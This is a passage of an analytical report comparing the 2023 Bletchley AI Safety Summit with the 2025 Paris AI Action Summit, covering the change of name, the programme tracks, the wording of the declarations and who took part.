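The report also makes Bouverot's other explanation, that governments should not just meet to meet, more believable. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission had counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI and complained that they produced only analysis, declarations and recommendations. Its members wanted to turn these into "concrete actions" and proposed founding the World AI Organization at the French summit. Bouverot had therefore endorsed both of her reasons in the report four months before she gave them to Haddad in Washington.

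The members had also begun to outline the meeting. They noted that existential risk had dominated discussion at Bletchley, although France had tried to emphasise the benefits as well. They suggested four subjects for France besides global governance: AI for the common good, innovation and openness, the future of work, and safe and secure systems. Safety was already the last of five listed subjects before the public had heard of an "Action Summit".

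The commission's report is good evidence of what Bouverot, the future special envoy, thought, but weaker evidence of what the government thought, because the commission worked independently of ministers. Its recommendations were a majority view, so Bouverot may not have agreed with all of them. The report also didn't propose a name for the summit, and referred to it only as the AI summit that France would host.

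At the hearing on 26 March, Stéphane Piednoir, the senator in the chair, called for less science fiction and more action, but he was talking about teaching the public about AI and had no part in organising the summit. According to the OPECST minutes, Bouverot called it the "prochain sommet mondial de l'IA" (next world AI summit), with neither "safety" nor "action" in the name. Someone chose "action" in the following weeks, but none of these papers records who or in which meeting.

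## What changed in the programme and the final statement

In March 2024, Bouverot's commission proposed five subjects for the French summit. All five appeared in the Paris programme as tracks, under slightly different names: trust in AI, global governance, work, public-interest AI, and innovation combined with culture. The list is older than the summit's new name, so the word "action" can't have produced it. But the tracks suited the name, and safety had a much smaller place in them than it had at Bletchley Park.

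### From eight roundtables to five tracks

On the first day at Bletchley, participants split into eight roundtables, whose conclusions are in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Four groups each discussed one kind of risk from frontier AI. The other four discussed what companies, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The French organisers divided their programme by policy area instead, so the two programmes match only roughly.

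| Bletchley roundtable, 2023 | Closest match in the Paris tracks, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Misuse, including biological and cyber attacks | Trust in AI (cybersecurity, malicious use) |
| Unpredictable leaps in capability | None |
| Loss of control | None |
| Harm to society, such as crime, election disruption and inequality | Trust in AI (information manipulation, discrimination) and public-interest AI |
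| What developers should do | Trust in AI (review of voluntary commitments) |
| What national policymakers should do | Parts of several tracks |
| What the international community should do | Global governance |
| What scientists should do | Trust in AI (scientific consensus, technical solutions) |

Two of the Paris tracks had no equivalent roundtable at Bletchley. In the track on work, the organisers wanted to connect observatories that measure how AI affects jobs. In the track on innovation and culture, they wanted organisations to adopt AI faster while respecting copyright and paying artists. The public-interest track covered data, open models and tools that any country could reuse. Participants at Bletchley had also discussed unequal access to AI, but mostly as something to bear in mind while dealing with frontier models. The governance track started from a complaint about who gets a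 say. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, seven countries took part in the major international AI initiatives and 119 were absent from all of them.

The organisers introduced the tracks by promising that "no subject will be avoided", and gave model safety as one example. Yet the agenda did not mention loss of control. Martin Tisné, the envoy for public-interest AI, wrote in the press kit that "society must remain in control", but he meant that people should decide together what AI is used for.

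Participants in the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control found that existing systems were relatively easy to control and posed no existential risk. Bouverot said something similar when she explained why Paris left the subject out. But the participants also thought there was too little evidence to rule out such a risk from future models, so they suggested that governments might restrict or even pause some frontier development while research continued. The Paris summit had no official session on that suggestion.

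The other missing subject, sudden leaps in capability, was more directly relevant to French policy. Participants in that roundtable saw benefits in open models, but warned that nobody can withdraw one with dangerous capabilities once it has been released. In Paris, open models were one of the public-interest track's main aims. The signatories of the final statement also made them the focus of their "solutions", without mentioning this risk.

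### Safety inside the trust track

The organisers justified treating safety as part of trust by arguing in the press kit that safety and security were "central to trust", and that AI could not serve the public interest without trust. In their view, Bletchley had started work on a scientific consensus, and it was time to add common standards and technical tools that anyone could use. This is the most favourable reading of "action", because it makes Paris the next stage of the work on safety.

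Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, put it more commercially in a UK government press release before the summit, calling safety "a crucial foundation for building trust and fostering adoption". The Bletchley signatories had also treated safety as a means to something else, saying it would let people enjoy the benefits of AI, but they spent most of their declaration on safety itself.

The trust track, under the envoy Guillaume Poupard, covered the effects of AI on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use, the manipulation of information, ethics and discrimination. The organisers announced that 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts would take part in a crisis exercise on the summit's second day, working through cyber emergencies involving AI systems. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* describes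 even closer ties to the earlier meetings, with members of the track working to improve the international network of AI safety institutes, the scientific report and the Seoul company commitments.

Safety therefore remained in the programme, and Neuillé was right that the trust theme continued the earlier discussions but was no longer "the central pillar". Because sessions ran in parallel, a delegate who was there throughout the summit could still miss most of the sessions.

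The handling of the International AI Safety Report shows how far safety had moved from the centre of the summit. Bengio gave the main presentation at the École normale supérieure four days before the summit opened, although the UK government records that the report's writers presented it "at the AI Action Summit". He presented it again on the summit's second day, at a side conference that the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) organised with Microsoft and other partners. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote RUSI's commentary, complained that the organisers had relegated discussion of the report to "a back room". Governments had asked for the report at Bletchley, and it was the fullest account of the science they had. A host who wanted to move from science to solutions had good reason to start the main programme with it.

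Many of the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework before Paris did so. But according to CSIS, none of them presented it at the summit, where they talked about innovation and showed new products instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the frameworks were presented in hotels around the city, at events that participants had organised in a hurry. The companies share the blame, since they chose to talk about products. But the organisers had said they would review existing commitments, and that was the only thing they had said they would do about them.

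Plenty of safety work took place elsewhere in Paris that week. The OECD listed an invitation-only event on 9 February, AI Safety Connect, with panels on safety at the leading laboratories and on coordination between the institutes. Other side events dealt with loss of control. CSIS had the impression that the investors and companies inside were attending a different summit from everyone else.

### The wording of the three texts

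Governments agreed a main text at each of the three summits. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) gives specific causes in its central passage on danger: "Substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". In the Seoul declaration, published by the UK government, leaders wrote more generally of the need to "maximize the benefits and address the broad range of risks from AI". The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) uses the word "risk" in only one sentence, which begins "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity".

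Counting a few words gives a rough measure of the change. The table covers the body of each official English text, without its title, footnotes or list of signatories. The count for "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", but the table leaves out "innovative" and "inclusivity".

| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Paris statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words (approximate) | 1,135 | 680 | 790 |
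| safe, safety | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| risk | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| innovation | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| inclusive | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| sustainable | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Even allowing for the texts' different lengths, "risk" became less frequent, falling from about 16 uses per thousand words at Bletchley to six in Seoul and one in Paris. Most of that fall came in Seoul, at a meeting that Britain co-hosted. But "safe" and "safety" rose from 13 uses per thousand words at Bletchley to about 18 in Seoul, before dropping to about eight in Paris.

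The Paris statement reads more like a development document than an industrial one. The word "innovation" is no more common in it than in the shorter Seoul text, although many commentators said that innovation replaced safety in Paris. If "innovative" is included, Seoul has five mentions and Paris still has three. "Sustainable" gained most, with five mentions in the Paris statement, and would have had six if the drafters had spelled out the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, as they did at the other two summits.

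### What a word count misses

The Paris text uses "safe" or "safety" six times, but never with a new promise. Two of the uses are in strings of approving adjectives, such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". One comes first in a list of topics for global reflection that also includes sustainable development and innovation. Another is in the phrase "Trust and Safety", and the last two refer to the earlier summits. At Bletchley the signatories had tied the word to tests, a research network and the responsibility of companies that build frontier models, and in Seoul to the creation of safety institutes.

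All of that is missing from the Paris statement, as is the word "frontier", which appears eight times in the Bletchley Declaration and twice in Seoul's. The signatories did not mention the safety institutes or Bengio's report. They commended the earlier summits and said "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic language, "note" is about the weakest way to acknowledge a commitment.

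Governments also left a task from Seoul unfinished. As Transformer's *Leaked* pointed out when a draft leaked, they had agreed there to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe. They had hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Transformer concluded that the text built on none of the earlier commitments. This is correct for dangerous capabilities but slightly too harsh overall, since disinformation was one of the concerns at Bletchley and the Paris signatories promised to keep working on it.

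The count also misses some of the concerns in the Paris statement. The signatories were worried about inequality between countries, market concentration, AI's energy use and its effects on jobs, but seldom called these things risks. Someone who thinks they are the main dangers of AI could reasonably find more about danger in the Paris text than in Seoul's. The count also leaves out Seoul's explicit passages about weapons and deception, which ministers put in a separate statement.

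The English text of the statement is the right one for counting mentions of safety. The Élysée marked the French version as a translation from English, and that version uses *sécurité* for "safety" in most places, so a count there would mix safety with security. The French version is titled *Déclaration*, which casts doubt on the development site eTrade for all's argument that the term "statement", instead of "declaration", was a sign of lower ambition.

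### Who wanted extreme risks left out

The obvious suspect is the Trump administration. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in the *Times* that the Americans had insisted on no references to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. If that report is right, France refused two of the three demands, because the statement has a passage on energy and the environment and several mentions of the UN. Only existential risk is absent, and the French organisers had no wish to include it anyway. (The Bletchley signatories had not used the word "existential" either, though they came close with "catastrophic".)

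The timing also suggests that the text was not a last-minute concession. Officials circulated a copy on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, as the statement "to be adopted" (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). American pressure may have discouraged anyone from adding a stronger passage on risk, but it is not needed to explain why the French did not write one.

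Another possible cause is the number of countries. CSIS thought that inviting more than 100 made consensus much harder, and a text for so many governments was always likely to be vaguer than one for 28. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since the signatories agreed on fairly detailed language about energy and labour markets.

The United States and Britain did not sign the final statement. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, a Downing Street spokesman denied that Britain was following the Americans and said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Vallance (2025), a minister, gave the same reasons in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to parliament, but said Britain agreed with much of the text. Twycross (2025), another minister,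 added in a letter that July that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

The British complaint about security is consistent with the statement's text. The Élysée noted in a footnote that the statement covered only civil uses of AI, but said the same had been true of previous summits. At Bletchley, that limit had not stopped governments from discussing cyberattacks and biotechnology. It is harder to know whether security was Britain's real motive. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, an Oxford University blog post, suspected that Britain wanted to align itself with Washington and also preferred lighter regulation than the EU.

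The final list, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the list. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several Bletchley countries had refused to sign, but a country's absence from the list does not by itself show that it refused.

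### The case that something was lost

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the strongest criticism of the summit, writing that discussions of risk "were not so much deprioritised as excised". This is accurate for extreme risks on the main stage, but not for the trust track, where some of the work from Bletchley continued. He also thought discussion of present harms had been muted. If so, Paris also failed to satisfy the people who had complained that Bletchley focused too much on the distant future.

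He thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit back to Bletchley's goals, because mixing extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would set their supporters against each other and weaken the results for all of them. He wanted separate talks on security risks, with technical experts and a tighter focus on the most advanced models. His argument does much to justify France's decision to widen the summit. If safety is better off in its own meetings, the bigger problem with Paris was that nobody had set up a replacement for the safety talks it displaced.

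In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Torchio (2025) also objected more to the result than to the wider agenda. She called Macron's ambition to cover subjects such as energy and climate commendable, but complained that the statement contained "no substantial commitments to AI safety" even though governments had just received the final version of the scientific report. She still saw an opportunity in the new emphasis on growth, provided Europe kept enforcing its own laws.

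Anthropic thanked the French government but called the summit a "missed opportunity". It wanted the next summit to prioritise keeping democracies ahead in AI, the security risks of advanced systems, and economic disruption. It asked governments to require companies by law to be transparent about their safety plans, and to measure dangers such as cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour with the help of outside evaluators. Keeping democracies ahead also suits Anthropic as an American AI company, and the Paris organisers had already given economic disruption its own track. The official texts most clearly support Anthropic's criticism on security risks, because the signatories in Paris made no commitments of the kind it wanted.

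### The case for losing the word

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the removal of "safety" from the name. He argued in Tech Policy Press that policymakers had adopted "AI safety" in 2023 because it was vague. He said they were embarrassed to endorse what he called science-fiction fears of extinction and afraid to dismiss them, so they used a term that covered both those fears and ordinary security threats. He thought this distracted from dangers that experts had good evidence for, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and help for amateurs trying to make biological or chemical weapons. He thought Britain and the United States should have signed the Paris statement to settle the matter.

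The Paris statement is poor evidence that dropping the word "safety" helps, though he is right that it meant different things to different people and that some of them stopped listening when they heard it. Of the dangers he listed, the signatories mentioned only disinformation, under the name "information integrity". They said nothing about weapons or cyberattacks, which the Bletchley signatories had covered under "safety", the term he disliked. The trust track did deal with cyberattacks and malicious use, so his argument works better for the programme than for the statement, which he wanted two more governments to sign.

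Tasioulas and colleagues also welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric, for a different reason. They thought the statement reflected widely shared concerns about human rights, sustainability, inclusion and especially work. This is a better defence of Paris, because the text does cover those subjects. But they still called the summit a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

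### Opportunity, competition or development

Observers who were less concerned with the name mostly agreed that the summit's subject had changed, but they described the new one differently. Rob Reich, a political theorist, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) that the summit marked a shift from risk and safety to "AI opportunity and national self-interest". He attributed the shift to French ambition, the open-source movement and the success of DeepSeek, which had become famous only weeks before the meeting. He did not list the new name as a cause. He also said DeepSeek had undermined the common argument that big companies support safety rules to limit competition, because a newcomer had caught up anyway. His colleague Fei-Fei Li, who gave the opening keynote, was more enthusiastic about the summit and wanted governments to be guided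 by "science, not science fiction".

*AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, reported that attention had moved "almost exclusively" to competition, although safety was still in the final communiqué. CSIS wrote that the concept of safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. The communiqué does use the word, as DFRLab reported, but CSIS is nearly right that the concept is missing.

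Dropping "safety" from the summit's name made room for at least two different agendas. The headlines followed the speeches, in which Macron talked about investment and Vice President Vance told delegates that he had come to discuss opportunity and not safety. The statement that the 60 signatories signed was about digital divides, sustainable growth and working conditions, and it called for governments to avoid market concentration.

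### How well the name fitted

The removal of "Safety" from the name was consistent with the programme and the final statement. Safety was one of five tracks, and the main text had only one sentence about risk, so the event would have been hard to call a safety summit. It is harder to argue that the new name caused this change, because governments had already cut most of their language about risk at the earlier Seoul summit, whose title didn't state a purpose.

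The word "Action" fitted the statement less well. The signatories wrote that they had "launched concrete actions", and listed three items under the words "To deliver on these priorities". The first was the launch of a platform for public-interest AI. In the second, they said they had "discussed" energy, which had led to shared knowledge and a welcome for a new observatory. In the third, on jobs, they recognised "the need to enhance our shared knowledge". They did not mention the next summit in India, although India was co-chair, and for follow-up they listed conferences organised by others. Bouverot had wanted to show that governments were not just meeting to meet, and only the first item in the statement clearly did so.

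## Which ministries, companies and civil-society groups took part

Bouverot had also said that she did not want the Paris summit to be a conversation "for the happy few". Between 1,000 and 1,500 people went to the Grand Palais in Paris, compared with about 150 at the Bletchley Park meeting. The French organisers also brought in artists, power companies, investors and kinds of ministries that had no visible part in the British summit. It is unclear how much the change of name contributed to this broader participation, because the host, venue and agenda also changed.

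### How many people came

The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), was published the day before the Bletchley meeting. It lists 27 foreign governments, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 universities, research institutes and campaign groups, and seven international organisations, but no individuals. These 120 bodies already exceeded the "around 100 attendees" that Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, had announced four weeks earlier, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). CSIS gives the cap as 100, but British officials counted about 150 people afterwards. When a Labour MP asked for their names in January 2024, the government replied that a more detailed list would follow once officials had dealt with data-protection rules, according to the UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024).

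No comparable list for the Paris summit seems to be public. The organisers published the membership of their preparatory working groups online, and Station F, the start-up campus that hosted the summit's business day, posted a 17-page list of speakers for that event, but neither is an attendance list for the Grand Palais. AI for Good, a United Nations platform for AI projects, reported almost 1,000 attendees on the first day. CSIS reported more than 1,000, and The News International's *World and tech leaders grapple with AI challenges at Paris summit* reported around 1,500 guests. The organisers had expected almost 100 countries, and according to the final statement on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, participants came from over 100.

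Some advance figures were much too high. Maddyness, a French start-up news site, expected over 100 heads of state, while CSIS later reported several dozen. Even so, the gap between the Bletchley and Paris figures is too large for any likely error to explain.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 150 | About 1,000 to 1,500 at the Grand Palais |
| Countries | 28, including Britain | About 100 |
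| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | No official total |
| Universities and civil society | 46 | No official total |
| Public list | Organisations only | Working groups and business-day speakers only |

The comparison is a little unfair to Britain, though, because most of the people in the Paris total came for the first day, a large forum of talks and round tables that France had in effect attached to the summit. The leaders' session the next morning was a separate meeting for heads of state and selected guests.

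### Who ran the two meetings

Britain ran its summit from the centre of government. The science and technology department, the prime minister's office and the Foreign Office jointly announced it in August 2023 in *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023). Sunak also had two personal representatives to prepare the meeting: Clifford, who ran the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser.

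The French preparations involved many more people. Under Bouverot, five envoys each ran one of the tracks. Some worked for the state, such as Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, who ran the governance track. Others came from outside it, such as Roxanne Varza, the director of Station F, who ran the track on innovation and culture. The foreign ministry coordinated the other ministries.

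A steering committee of governments, international bodies, companies, universities and civil society met five times. India sat on it and co-chaired the governance group. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists some 40 countries and institutions on the committee and more than 700 people in the working groups, while the French Foreign Ministry put the figures at 30 and 800.

The trust group, which dealt with safety, had members from more than 20 states, some 50 civil-society organisations and about 30 companies, almost as many as were on the whole Bletchley guest list. Although safety had a smaller share of the Paris programme, many organisations worked on it beforehand. But a working group has much less influence than a two-day meeting with ministers, and little of what this one discussed reached the final statement.

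Unlike Britain, France also involved an investment office. On 29 November 2024, Bouverot; Clara Chappaz, the state secretary for AI; and Bruno Bonnell, who ran the state investment plan France 2030, invited researchers and companies to propose "Convergence IA" challenges, projects meant to show how useful AI could be to humanity. The French government's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) lists 5 December as the application deadline and mid-January as the time for presenting first results. Applicants could enter projects already under way or products already on the market.

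The French government later counted 35 challenges with more than 700 participants. Foreign organisations led over a third of the challenges. The teams showed their work at the Grand Palais and Station F. The organisers had so little time that they mostly collected things to display, but this brought in laboratories and small companies that would have been unlikely to have a place at Bletchley.

### The ministries that came with the new subjects

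The culture ministry coordinated the summit's cultural contributions with Varza and organised a free public weekend on 8 and 9 February, according to its *Madame Rachida Dati, ministre de la Culture, annonce le week-end culturel*. On Saturday, visitors to the national library could chat with AI imitations of King Francis I and the novelist Marguerite Duras, or look at press cartoons about AI from around the world. On Sunday, artists showed works about facial recognition and other everyday technologies at the Conciergerie, a medieval palace. The ministry also wanted France to raise the question of copyright internationally while AI companies were negotiating over artists' work.

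The environment ministry did more to recruit new participants. From October 2024, one of its units convened international standards bodies to discuss how to measure AI's environmental impact. It also worked with the research institute Inria on a position paper with contributions from 36 partners, and with Hugging Face on a competition that judged models on their energy use as well as their accuracy. On the day of the leaders' session, the minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, held a forum at her ministry and announced a coalition for sustainable AI. The Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Lancement d’une coalition mondiale pour une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025) gives the number of partners as 91. Ten governments supported the coalition, including Britain, which declined to sign the summit's main statement.

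The roles of the labour and health ministries are harder to establish. Sana de Courcelles, the envoy for the future of work, had a group of almost 40 representatives of governments, employers, workers, universities and companies. The organisers named neither ministry in their press kit, but they wrote that "a number of French ministries" had contributed, so both may still have taken part. Health was certainly one of the subjects covered. The organisers of the Convergence challenges especially wanted projects on health, the environment, work and transport, and the health insurer Alan was one of the French companies with a place at the Grand Palais.

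Some other countries sent more senior people to Paris than to Bletchley. A junior minister for technology represented India at Bletchley, but its prime minister co-chaired the Paris summit. China sent a vice-minister of science to Bletchley and a vice-premier to Paris. The United States sent its vice-president both times. The published lists don't show whether foreign labour, culture or environment ministers also came, because the British list has only countries and the French equivalent is missing.

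### Companies at Bletchley and in Paris

Bletchley's industry list extended beyond frontier laboratories. It included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but also the chip companies Nvidia, Arm, Graphcore and Samsung, the defence companies Palantir and Helsing, and young companies such as Adept and Imbue. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 bodies had their headquarters in the United States. The list had no companies from outside the technology industry, such as power suppliers, banks or carmakers.

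The frontier developers came to Paris too. *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* (Rojas, 2025) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as expected attendees. Chappaz also announced Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, and executives from the consulting firm Accenture, the browser maker Mozilla and the messaging service Signal. The French start-ups Pigment and Alan, neither of which builds frontier models, got places at the Grand Palais to meet researchers and heads of state. The organisers expanded the Bletchley guest list more than they replaced it.

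The membership of the sustainable AI coalition is probably the fullest official list of companies connected with the Paris summit. It has 39 companies, including the electricity suppliers EDF and Engie, the equipment maker Schneider Electric, the water and waste company Veolia, several data-centre operators, and L'Oréal. Only seven of the 39 had been on the Bletchley list: Cohere, Hugging Face, IBM, Mistral, Naver, Nvidia and Salesforce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are not among the 39. Eight investors also joined the coalition, including Crédit Agricole and Eurazeo.

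That list covers only one initiative, and a coalition about energy will naturally attract energy companies, so it is not a representative sample of everyone in Paris. It does show that the environmental theme gave a new set of companies a reason to take part, and that the developers whose models use a great deal of electricity did not join at the start. Among chip makers, Nvidia attended both summits, and its rival AMD was new in Paris.

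### The business day at Station F

The largest gathering of companies took place on 11 February at Station F, across the city from the leaders' session. La French Tech's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a press release from the government's programme for start-ups, called this Business Day an integral part of the official programme. The state investment bank Bpifrance, the start-up lobby France Digitale, the trade association Numeum and Station F organised the day with support from the economy ministry's department for enterprise. About a dozen trade associations and ten foreign partners also took part.

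The day had four parts. Companies showed what they used AI for, speakers discussed its economic opportunities in different industries, public and private investors talked about financing, and start-ups met potential customers. The organisers invited financiers and companies of every size, from start-ups to large groups. Guests needed a separate invitation, even if they had a pass for the Grand Palais. France Digitale expected more than 2,000 people and Maddyness more than 3,000. Both forecasts are higher than the usual estimates for the summit itself.

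The published programme had no section on safety, although its second strand covered the "challenges" of AI for companies and their workers. Chappaz told Maddyness that the best way to support French companies was "by giving them contracts". Macron also came to Station F. He warned that if Europe left AI to the Americans and the Chinese, it could write excellent rules and have no industry to apply them to (The National, 2025).

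Andrea Miotti of Control AI criticised the summit as a French industry fair, and Bouverot partly agreed. She called it "a mix of VivaTech, Choose France, and a diplomatic event". VivaTech, a technology trade fair held in Paris every year, and Choose France, the investors' event at Versailles, are both commercial.

But the idea for the Business Day came from outside government. France Digitale had brought AI entrepreneurs, engineers and investors together every year for over eight years, and its representative told French Tech Journal that it had first planned "to do the same event we do every year". Then several other organisations suggested a bigger day about the business uses of AI, and the summit's organisers asked France Digitale to provide one. Thousands of people from start-ups would probably have met in Paris that year whatever the summit was called, but their meeting became part of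 a summit of heads of state.

### What the consultations asked and found

The French also sought the public's ideas through an online consultation, which the civic technology company Make.org ran from 16 September to 4 November 2024. Make.org's partners included the French Digital Council, which advises the government, and institutes at Sciences Po and the École normale supérieure. Make.org asked: "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" People could reply with their own proposals and vote for or against other people's. The consultation drew 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes, according to Make.org's 2024 report of the same title.

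Make.org sorted the 502 proposals it accepted by their votes. It classed those with more than 60% in favour as consensus, and those with less support and more than 15% against as controversial. Analysts then combined similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

The popular idea that drew the most proposals, 34, was to monitor the spread of AI and better define its role in society. It included keeping AI under human control to prevent abuses and "potential loss of control", and one slogan was "control AI before it controls us". Some of these participants were thinking more of human contact and human decisions than of a system escaping its operators. Still, participants raised a worry close to the one at Bletchley without being prompted, although Bouverot had said that a summit about frontier models would mean little to ordinary citizens.

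The next most common popular ideas were to limit AI to certain uses, with 27 proposals, and to agree on global ethics and governance, with 20. Voters were split on the largest group of all, 56 proposals for using AI to simplify dealings with the administration. They were also split on stopping the use of AI altogether.

These results need some caution because the participants chose to take part and so were not a representative sample. Make.org compared their age and sex with French population statistics, which suggests that most were French, although the organisers referred to citizens from around the world. The question also assumed that AI could serve the public good, so anyone who doubted that had to dispute the premise in their answer.

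The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, ran a separate consultation for experts. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* describes gathering the views of more than 200 people and organisations on five continents, including academics, charities and unions. The combined results, published in Make.org's *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, set out five priorities with related deliverables, including an international scientific panel on AI risks, a report card on whether companies kept their commitments, clear thresholds for oversight, mandatory efficiency standards for models, and an initiative for shared AI resources.

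Bouverot thanked the participants and was pleased that they were "calling us to action", which she described as the summit's purpose. The organisers of the consultations, however, summed up the participants' message as a demand for stronger regulation. The summit took up the proposal for shared resources, which was already a French aim, but in its final statement governments did not agree to a report card, thresholds or mandatory standards.

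The consultations probably came too late to change much. Make.org's report is dated 21 November, and the joint results came out on 9 December at a conference in Paris. In a note dated 26 November, France had already told the other EU governments that the summit's three main products could be a platform for open and inclusive AI, work on sustainability, and clearer global governance. The working groups had been sending in suggestions since June. The organisers may have seen early results, but it seems more likely that they used the consultations to support plans they already had.

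Britain had also consulted outside groups before the Bletchley summit, but on a much smaller scale. Officials published a summary of their discussions with these groups and advertised a question-and-answer session on LinkedIn, according to the update notes on the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction. The results of the French consultation were public, so people can check which of their ideas were left out of the summit.

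### Unions, charities and people who felt left out

The Bletchley list included no trade unions or environmental groups. Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and experts, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter to Sunak that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The complaint was right about workers but less fair about critics of the industry, since the list included the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, all of which study AI's current harms.

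Others organised the AI Fringe, a series of events alongside the Bletchley summit, to give a platform to "all communities – including those historically underrepresented". It included a People's Panel on AI and sessions with academics and companies. Its organisers described it as a complement to the official summit, not a protest against it.

Several of these groups had a better position in Paris. Employers' organisations and unions took part in the work track. Climate Change AI, a research group, and the Shift Project, a French energy think tank, joined the environment ministry's coalition. Forus, a worldwide network of development charities, announced it would be at the Grand Palais. More than 500 organisations attended five civil-society meetings during the preparations.

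Linda Griffin of Mozilla told Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* that the French had done "a good job of broadening the tent". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, hoped that Paris would be "the floor and not the ceiling" for civil-society participation. Mozilla's foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute had already been at Bletchley, so they gained less than others did from the wider participation that Griffin and Marcus praised.

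Having more guests did not necessarily spread influence more widely, and countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America often had only a marginal role in the week. Schoemaker wrote in *Where Are All The People?* that many observers had found the summit more of a trade fair for French ambitions in AI. Sandra Wachter thought the United States, China and, to a lesser extent, the EU still dominated the discussion, while other countries affected by AI had no voice in it. In New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit*, one participant called Paris a missed opportunity to deal with global inequality. Another, Laura Kupe, had helped run an official side event about AI in what she called Global Majority countries, meaning mainly those in the same three regions.

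About 70 students also took part on the margins of the summit, drafting an action plan at the École normale supérieure, according to the Fondation de l'ENS's *AI in the city*. Bouverot chaired the school's board, and its AI and Society Institute had helped to run the consultations, so the organisers were sometimes involving groups they already had ties to.

Some people rejected the summit outright. A few days before it, La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and other associations launched Hiatus, a coalition to resist the spread of AI. On 10 February the philosopher Éric Sadin and the journalist Éric Barbier held a counter-summit at a Paris theatre, where people from various professions talked about what AI was doing to their work. These critics objected mostly to AI's effects on jobs, rights and the environment. The French had added all these subjects to the agenda, but that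 did not satisfy them.

### Where the safety organisations went

Safety researchers met mainly at their own events. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February, the same two days as the summit's official science conference outside the city. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* shows how much the association's programme overlapped with French interests. The researcher Kate Crawford spoke there about AI's harm to the environment and wanted regulators to demand a full account of companies' energy use. Another session was about using citizens' assemblies to decide which values AI systems should follow.

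Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* mentions another event in the days before the summit, on auditing, standards, disclosure and the evaluation of AI systems. The partnership, a non-profit whose members include companies and charities, had been a guest at Bletchley. A safety researcher could have filled a week in Paris with the pre-summit event, AI Safety Connect on 9 February and other side events about loss of control, all held outside the Grand Palais.

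The fringe events in 2025 covered the risks that Bletchley had put first, whereas those in 2023 had covered harms that Bletchley neglected. The reversal was not complete. The Future Society ran the official expert consultation, and Bengio spoke at many side events. Some people also preferred the fringe, including Griffin, who valued the Paris events for "freer conversations", in which participants could be angry about the power of a few companies.

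The Future of Life Institute first tried to influence the main event, and made Imane Bello its AI Action Summit Lead. In November 2024, *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2024) grouped the institute's proposals for the programme under the organisers' own three headings, "science", "solutions" and "standards". Accepting the French framework evidently gained the institute little, and by the end of the summit it was urging countries not to sign the final statement, which it considered vague and unambitious.

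### How much the name explains

Clifford said Bletchley was kept small because the venue had little space and the organisers wanted a tight focus. The lack of space had nothing to do with the summit's name. The Grand Palais, which had just been an Olympic venue, could hold a larger crowd than Bletchley Park. The tight focus did involve safety, since a meeting on frontier risks needs fewer kinds of guest than one on work, culture and energy. But the guest list was short because of the subject, which a host can broaden without renaming the summit.

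The Seoul summit also dropped "safety" from its name and widened its agenda, yet it was smaller than Bletchley, so dropping the word is not enough by itself to make a summit grow. The comparison is imperfect because Seoul's hosts had only six months to prepare, while France had most of a year after Seoul.

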